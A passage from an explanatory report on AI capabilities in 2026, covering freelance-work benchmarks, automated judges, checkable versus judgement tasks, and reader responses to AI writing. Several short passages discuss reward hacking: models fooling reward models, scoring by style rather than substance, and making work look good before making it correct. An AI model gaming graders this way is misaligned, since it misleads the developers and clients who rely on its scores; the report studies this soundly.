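The test conditions have also become more generous. In 2025 the agents usually had an hour for each project and spent $2.34 on average. By July 2026 they had 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The benchmark's makers told Brand and Burnham that longer time limits and more software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%. Most of the later rise must therefore have come from something else, most likely better models.

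Every project also counts equally toward an automation rate, although prices in the index go up to $22,500, so a rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI could earn 41.3% of what the freelancers earned. Manus had an automation rate of 2.5% in 2025, but the six projects it passed were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects.

An AI deliverable that passes may still cost more than a professional's. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, its 38 accepted deliverables would have cost about $950 each, while the average project in the index cost a client $633. Actual spending was lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most projects would not reach it. But the client would also have had to pay someone to find the 38 good deliverables among the 240.

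### What falling short looks like

In one project in the index, a client wants their engagement ring redesigned with a different centre stone. The current stone is an emerald cut, which is rectangular with trimmed corners, and the new one is a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The job is to deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

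The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models. Up close, though, the prongs that hold the stone in place were crude rounded shapes, and the Center called the design unprofessional. A client who saw only a small picture of the ring might be pleased, but a jeweller making it from the 3D model would probably have to redo the prongs first.

The Center also published Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company and its bathroom redesign. The Center judged that a client would not accept any of the three projects as finished work, though all three clearly improved on earlier models' work.

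Failures in 2025 were often much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In another case, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

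### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between the benchmarks comes from what the AI has to produce. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually result in text or an Office file. Remote Labor Index projects mostly result in visual or audio work. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text.

Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the index because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would have revealed little. They also left out business writing and sales copy. With these categories included, the automation rate would presumably have started well above 2.5%. Excluding them was reasonable for a benchmark meant to track progress over several years, but it means the rate probably underestimates how much freelance work AI can do.

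The AI agents were also at a disadvantage because they worked on Linux computers, which cannot run some standard professional programs such as Photoshop. They had to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

Another possible explanation is that the freelance projects are longer. They took people 29 hours on average, compared with about 7 for GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, also found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer.

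But in the Remote Labor Index's July 2026 results, AI success rates stayed level or rose slightly as human completion time increased. The Center explains that models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, but can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours. Longer tasks are probably harder within one kind of work, but the effect probably disappears because the index mixes so many kinds. The three newest models passed only 15, 20 and 38 projects, so a moderate decline could also have gone undetected. Either way, length does little to explain why scores on the index are so low. The Center concluded that it should not summarise its results as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, which some forecasters use to measure progress.

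### Automated judges and critics

Human grading is slow and expensive, so both teams built automated graders. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader ran on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts about deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that models tend to favour their own output. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

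The Center for AI Safety's judge was more ambitious. It was an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted its pass mark on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their projects, as human evaluators had done. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
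|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

*Automation rate on the Remote Labor Index*

The automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3, but it still put the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge may therefore be good enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the last one. Comparing its scores with those from human evaluators is misleading, however. GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% with the automated judge and Fable 5 scored 15.8% with human evaluators, yet people accepted Fable 5's work two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5's.

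GPT-5.5's version of the bathroom project shows how such errors can happen. The brief asked for realistic pictures of the redesigned room and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge must open the 3D file and inspect it to notice these faults. AI agents are still poor at operating that kind of software, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that an AI worker is most likely to leave. The problem may get worse for a time if models learn to make their work look good before they learn to make it correct.

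Such a judge can still be useful as a critic during the work. In the July 2026 tests, a second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it did not publish the size of the improvement. A critic helps even if it finds only some of the faults, but a judge that misses the rest will pass work that a client would reject.

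### What high scores would not show

Even an AI that scored 100% on both benchmarks might be unable to do the jobs the tasks are drawn from. Brand and Burnham's main reservation is that the tasks are self-contained. The AI gets one set of instructions, with all the information it needs and nothing irrelevant, and produces one deliverable. In most offices, much of the work is finding out what the client wants, which of several conflicting files is current, and whether company policy allows the obvious solution. Aims also change partway through. A designer may understand the brief only after showing a client three sketches and learning that the client dislikes them all.

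The benchmarks exclude much professional work by design. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index could still do worse than people at the work the index omits. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

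Some evidence suggests that these omissions matter. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on this version, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Professionals would have done worse too, but nobody tested them on the shorter prompts, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline is specific to AI.

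APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30%, when GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files are only one possible reason for the gap. The benchmark's developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and an AI grader scores the answers against a list of criteria instead of comparing them with a person's work.

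Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks are closer to an ordinary job because, as Hong and colleagues explain, the models have to gather the context themselves. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but it was among the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's tests that month.

Brand and Burnham expect that AI with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change professional jobs without eliminating them, much as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results.

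## Work that can be checked and work that needs judgement

AI does some kinds of work much better than others. A common explanation is that it improves fastest where a computer can check success. If that is right, humans should keep their lead in quality longest in tasks that need judgement, where nobody can check success quickly and clearly, such as choosing a research direction, designing a useful experiment or deciding whether an argument is sound.

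### Why training favours work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts, so the developer needs a reward signal that identifies which attempts succeeded. The signal has to be fast and inexpensive to produce, and high reward has to be hard for the model to earn without succeeding.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a million graded attempts. A program that takes one second per check could grade them in 12 days on one computer, or in three hours on a hundred. The experts who compared GDPval deliverables took over an hour per comparison. At that speed, a million comparisons would take 500 people a year.

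Money cannot solve the problem when results are slow to arrive. It may take two years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

Developers can avoid the cost and delay of human grading by training a reward model to imitate the graders. But a reward model is easier to fool, as the best-of-n experiments showed, and training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest. An essay can score well by sounding learned, whereas a proof checker will reject a proof that merely sounds convincing.

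### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress: Epoch's capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well each curve predicted the later ones.

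Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit for the other three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that developers have deliberately targeted these fields and that answers in them are easy to verify automatically, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. This pattern is consistent with the checkability hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, because none of the four measures concentrates on judgement tasks. Developers also began using more computing power for each answer at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the speed-up.

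WeirdML fits the hypothesis poorly. A program scores it by measuring how accurate the model's code is, yet progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has neglected restrictive conditions like WeirdML's, which allow five submissions and no outside tools. The analysis could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If the training explanation is right, automatic checking makes fast progress possible, but only if developers train models on that kind of work.

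### Mathematics

Mathematics offers the strictest checking, and in 2026 AI solved problems there that had defeated the best human mathematicians.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs of points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

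By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the map. A single map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone can confirm such an example with algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

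Decades of human work had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices from about n^3 to about n^2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and in November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

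The most famous result also came in November. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this puts the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with Claude. He posted a four-page note and the proof, written entirely in the language of the proof checker Lean. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof in an announcement that expressed "full confidence" that it is correct (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

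This last proof was joint work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A comparison of AI alone with people alone therefore has to rest on the other results, where AI has surpassed the best that mathematicians had managed in decades of trying.

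Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem, which for a well-known conjecture usually means reading a short definition.

A proof can be certified in Lean even if nobody can understand it. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines. Reading it at one second per line, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. As a way to establish that the statement is true, the proof could hardly be better. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a statement is true and to borrow the methods for other problems, and a clear 40-page paper would be better for that.

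A proof checker does not assess whether a problem was worth solving. People posed all of these problems, and generations of mathematicians had already decided that they mattered. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems, but very little evidence about whether it can choose good ones.

### Software

Software falls between mathematics and work that needs judgement. Tests can show that a program does what it should on the cases they cover, but not that the next programmer will understand the code or that it fits the rest of the project.

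METR (2026) measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, on which a patch, or proposed change to the code, succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI patches to three well-known open-source projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, or add it to the project, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written it.

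The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier standards. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%, meaning the maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human ones.

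Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. At 55%, the gap would be smaller but still over 15 points.

The tests often passed work that a maintainer would send back, but they seldom rejected good work. METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and found a good one for only one issue in 27.

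Some of the rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem at all. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting patches accepted, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

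METR did not conclude that AI cannot write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. On the other hand, METR made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests, which real projects often require.

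If the checkability hypothesis holds within software, scores from tests should rise faster than scores from maintainers. They did, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The study therefore shows a gap between the two scores, but not whether it is growing.

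Newer models may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the latest one in the study. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in June 2026, directly measures whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks. For each task, the project's maintainer wrote criteria covering correct behaviour, the risk of breaking existing features and four other aspects of the code. A grader using these criteria can notice problems that a test suite would miss, such as a brittle solution or an edit to a file that should not have been changed.

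Results from OpenAI's own research work show that AI agents can fail at tasks even when their output is fairly easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Engineers can test inference code fairly easily by measuring its speed and comparing its output with that of the old code, so the agents probably failed because the work is hard.

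### Designing tests and judging arguments

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of November 2026, which included tasks that need judgement as well as the software tasks for which METR is known. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good evaluation is hard because the designer must pick an ability that matters, find a task that isolates it and foresee how a model might score well without having the ability.

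METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same article reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The most natural way to reconcile these statements, though not the only one, is that the bar stands for a competent attempt and a useful evaluation has to be better than that. On that reading, AI has gone from poor to passable in a year but has not yet produced an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use.

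In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the collection described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), since it had already used that collection in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The collection covers questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by debating. Cooper and colleagues reason that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but both sides can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious.

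The collection has 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields. Human experts rated each critique for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how well it rebuts the point it attacks. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

One position in the collection is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique at or near zero, because a statement about what somebody believes is factual, whatever the belief is about. A better critique is that the premise that all her beliefs are true isn't purely factual.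 Some of her beliefs are moral, so anyone who accepts that premise has already accepted a moral claim. The experts gave this critique almost full marks. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

Cooper and colleagues found that models with better general abilities tended to agree more with the experts. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually did not help, although reasoning models brought much faster progress in mathematics.

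Judgement tasks are hard to build as well as to solve. Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, so a model's score mostly reflects how well it agrees with one careful person. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and those are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore raise its score by recognising the style of the writing without getting any better at philosophy. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, training might well teach the model to do this.

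METR (2026) noticed a similar weakness in a different setting when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some very hard software tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited this verdict to verifiable tasks.

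### Research ideas and papers

The first judgement of a research idea's quality can differ greatly from the eventual result. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 language technology researchers to write ideas or to review them alongside an AI's. The reviewers, who did not know which ideas were the AI's, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' and slightly less feasible.

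The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea assigned to them at random and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers rated the papers, again without knowing whether a person or the AI had thought of the idea. The ratings of the AI's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

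The AI in these studies is two years old, and newer models may have better ideas, but the problem with judging those ideas is more lasting. Experts who read only a proposal overrated the AI's ideas, so a developer who used their ratings as a reward would have trained the model to write exciting proposals. Getting a more accurate rating took over 100 hours of expert work per idea.

A complete AI-written paper passed peer review in 2025. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three such papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and only one scored high enough for acceptance. The company then withdrew it, as planned. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, so the result showed that AI could write a modest publishable paper.

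OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company measures its agents against a "research intern", who carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. This division of labour fits the idea that judgement is AI's weak point, but it is not independent evidence for it, because OpenAI also wants to keep people in control and might reserve these decisions for them even if its models decided equally well.

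### A lasting divide or a lag

The evidence allows two readings. AI may remain worse at tasks that need judgement than at work that can be checked, because judgement tasks lack the kind of reward that made AI so good at mathematics, or it may catch up as developers learn to train judgement.

If the divide is lasting, scores on judgement tasks will level off while scores on checkable tasks keep rising. Models trained on expert ratings will produce work that impresses those experts at first but disappoints once its results are known, as the AI's research ideas did. If judgement only lags, scores on judgement tasks will follow the same path as scores on checkable tasks, with a delay that does not grow, and the work will still look good once its results are known.

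AI's judgement has clearly improved, which rules out the most extreme form of a divide between work that can be checked and work that needs judgement. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose within a year, and models with better general abilities tend to judge arguments better. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has also risen steeply, even though human evaluators have to judge that work. Developers can turn judgement into a reward, as with the maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode, and Cooper and colleagues made their collection to improve AI's reasoning on questions without a right answer.

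Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, presents evidence for the other side. He compared the length of the tasks that models can finish 80% of the time in real work at AI companies with the length implied by METR's benchmark. The benchmark length was 33 times the real one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times for Google's, and he finds that the gap is growing. But the benchmark lengths are extrapolated from another index, and real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in many ways besides being harder to check. His comparison is therefore better evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities than that the need for judgement explains the gap.

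Neither reading is likely to be right for every kind of judgement, because much depends on how long an expert needs to recognise good work. A maintainer can review a patch in minutes or hours, and Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. Developers can collect many thousands of such ratings, so AI will probably catch up in this kind of work, as it is already doing in design. It takes months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and there are few examples to learn from, so the human lead is likely to last longer there.

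People learn to choose research directions from a few slow and noisy results, so fast rewards are not strictly necessary. It is unclear whether AI can do the same, either by learning from far fewer examples than it needs today or by carrying over what it learned from checkable work. Trends will not settle this soon, since METR's Matt Putz expects them to remain hard to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. Repeating the experiment on research ideas with each new generation of models would be a more direct test. If AI ideas kept losing more of their appeal than human ideas after being carried out, that would suggest a lasting divide between checkable work and work that needs judgement.

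## Writing, art and the preference for human work

Creative work needs judgement too, but people who judge it often care about more than the work itself. Suppose a magazine receives two identical poems, one from a woman who wrote it in the week after her husband died and the other from someone who asked a language model for a poem about grief. Many readers would still value the first more, and some would feel cheated if they learned that the poem that had moved them came from the model.

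"Quality" in creative work can refer to the piece itself or to its origin, meaning who made it, how much effort it took and what experience it drew on. Blind comparisons measure the quality of the piece itself, because the judges don't know its origin. In labelling experiments, everyone sees the same piece and only the stated maker changes, so any difference in ratings reflects the value people place on origin.

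### The piece itself

Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to AI prose in 2025, until researchers trained a model on the books of the author it had to imitate. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's prose and a description of what should happen in the excerpt. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works.

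The 28 writers and 516 college graduates from the general public then read pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, and chose the better-written one in each pair. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

| AI system | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | about 27% | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |

*Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt; the top row follows from the published odds ratios*

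A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) reports an even larger swing among the experts, from about 17% to 62%. General readers preferred the AI's prose even without fine-tuning, so the result in the top row depends on who is judging. The general readers also barely agreed with each other, while the experts agreed moderately well.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed features of the prose that trained writers dislike. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers were less likely to choose those with high detection scores. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of that link.

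The contest suited the fine-tuned models in some ways. They had been trained on this kind of imitation, while the human writers had to give up their own voices. Nobody had to invent a plot or sustain one beyond a page or two. Still, although GPT-4o is now an old model and the fine-tuned models cost a median of only $81 per author, expert readers preferred their writing to that of promising professionals.

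Later tests with the general public had similar results. More than 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence set up an informal blind test of eight stories of about 350 words each, and readers preferred the AI's stories to those of award-winning authors, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

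*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, reports a more formal test. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by AI (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*). Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging (Il Foglio, *If the stories written by AI are more in line*, 2026). But with only three stories on each side, one dull human story could produce much of the difference, however many people read it.

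In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), participants rated two AI paintings and two human ones almost equally, with averages of 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5. Yet one AI painting easily beat the human painting it was paired with, and the other clearly lost. With so few paintings, a different selection could have put either group ahead.

In 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a larger test of pictures, showing readers 24 well-regarded human works and 26 AI pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which analysed the answers of 11,123 people, reports that the median respondent identified 60% correctly and that the two most popular favourites were both AI-made. The respondents most hostile to AI art picked an AI favourite 47% of the time, slightly less than the 52% expected by chance. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art and presumably sent in their best, so the test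 measured AI combined with human selection.

People may keep more of a lead in longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from published fiction. They preferred the human translations, which they praised for immersion and naturalness. Every automatic measure, including language models acting as judges, favoured the AI translations, so a publisher who relied on those measures would miss the readers' preference.

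### Good pieces that are too much alike

Comparing pieces one pair at a time cannot show whether a thousand of them resemble each other. Suppose a thousand couples each ask a model for a wedding poem, and each gets a graceful one that compares love to a river. Every couple may be delighted, but a guest who attends five of the weddings will start to notice the similarity, and an editor compiling an anthology could use only one or two of the poems.

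Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for this kind of sameness with 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They used another program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

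Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but the raw scores exaggerate it.

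Counting ideas is a more direct method. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. Neither team gave the same prompts to people. "Time is a river" was a cliché long before language models existed, so a crowd of people might use it often too.

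In an earlier experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model and had others write alone. Evaluators found the stories written with access to these ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories also resembled each other more than those that people wrote alone.

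Variety affects the quality of the best work as well as the amount of repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and a model write equally good stories on average, but the quality of the model's stories varies half as much. The best of 1,000 human stories would be about 3.2 human standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 model stories only about 1.6. The model would need billions of attempts to match the best human story. Stories with similar ideas can still differ in quality, but literature depends heavily on its best works, so equal averages would not show that AI had caught up.

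On creativity tests, AI matches the average person but trails the most creative people, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, which covers a study in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Such tests are very different from writing a novel. The writers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues are closer to the best writers, and several have since won major fellowships or book contracts, but they were imitating other authors. Neither comparison tests AI against the best writers working at full length in their own voices.

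### What a label changes

Readers usually rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Telling people that AI had written or helped write a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce the penalty by giving the AI human traits, changing the story's perspective and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these methods worked reliably. Readers enjoyed the text less because it seemed less authentic.

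In a 2024 experiment that swapped the labels on stories by humans and ChatGPT, people reacted worse to stories they believed were AI-written, regardless of who had written them (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*).

Labels affect pictures and music as well. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI labels made music less appealing. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis of labelling experiments, found that an AI label slightly weakened people's perceptual and emotional responses and had a moderate effect on judgements of knowledge and meaning. We would expect this if people value a work's origin. Readers are likely to find more meaning in the widow's poem than in the model's, even though it scans no better. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art described as a human-AI collaboration less than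 human art but more than AI art.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling short stories as AI-written. Readers gave the stories an average of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But the experiment had only about 250 participants, roughly 85 per group, and their ratings varied widely. The researchers could easily have missed a drop of 6%, which would be about 0.3 points.

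### Whether people pay for human origin

In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work. But they didn't have to spend any money to say this, and an experiment with real money gave a different result.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. To read the ending, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend a few minutes copying out text. The group with the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about 18 cents (a difference of 0.2 cents) and nearly the same amount of work. People who said they would pay more for human writing rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation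 lower, but they also offered about the same under either label.

The experiment tests a weak form of the preference. Participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended. They also decided in private, with a few cents at stake, whereas someone who buys a novel as a gift may care how the choice makes them look.

Sales figures reflect ordinary buying more closely. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books. Books with signs of AI writing sold less than human-written ones. Buyers may have avoided AI, but those books may also have been worse or had less marketing.

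Publishers have treated human authorship as important. KWBU's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University lost the deal after an editor accused him of using AI. The student says he is innocent, according to a Wall Street Journal story linked in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). *StoryScope* (2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 over allegations that about 78% of it was AI-generated.

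In both cases the publisher had wanted the text, which did not change when doubts arose about its origin. This does not prove that readers would have cared as much as the publishers did. US copyright requires sufficient human creative control, so a publisher may also fear that it cannot stop others from copying an AI-written novel.

### When labels are missing or false

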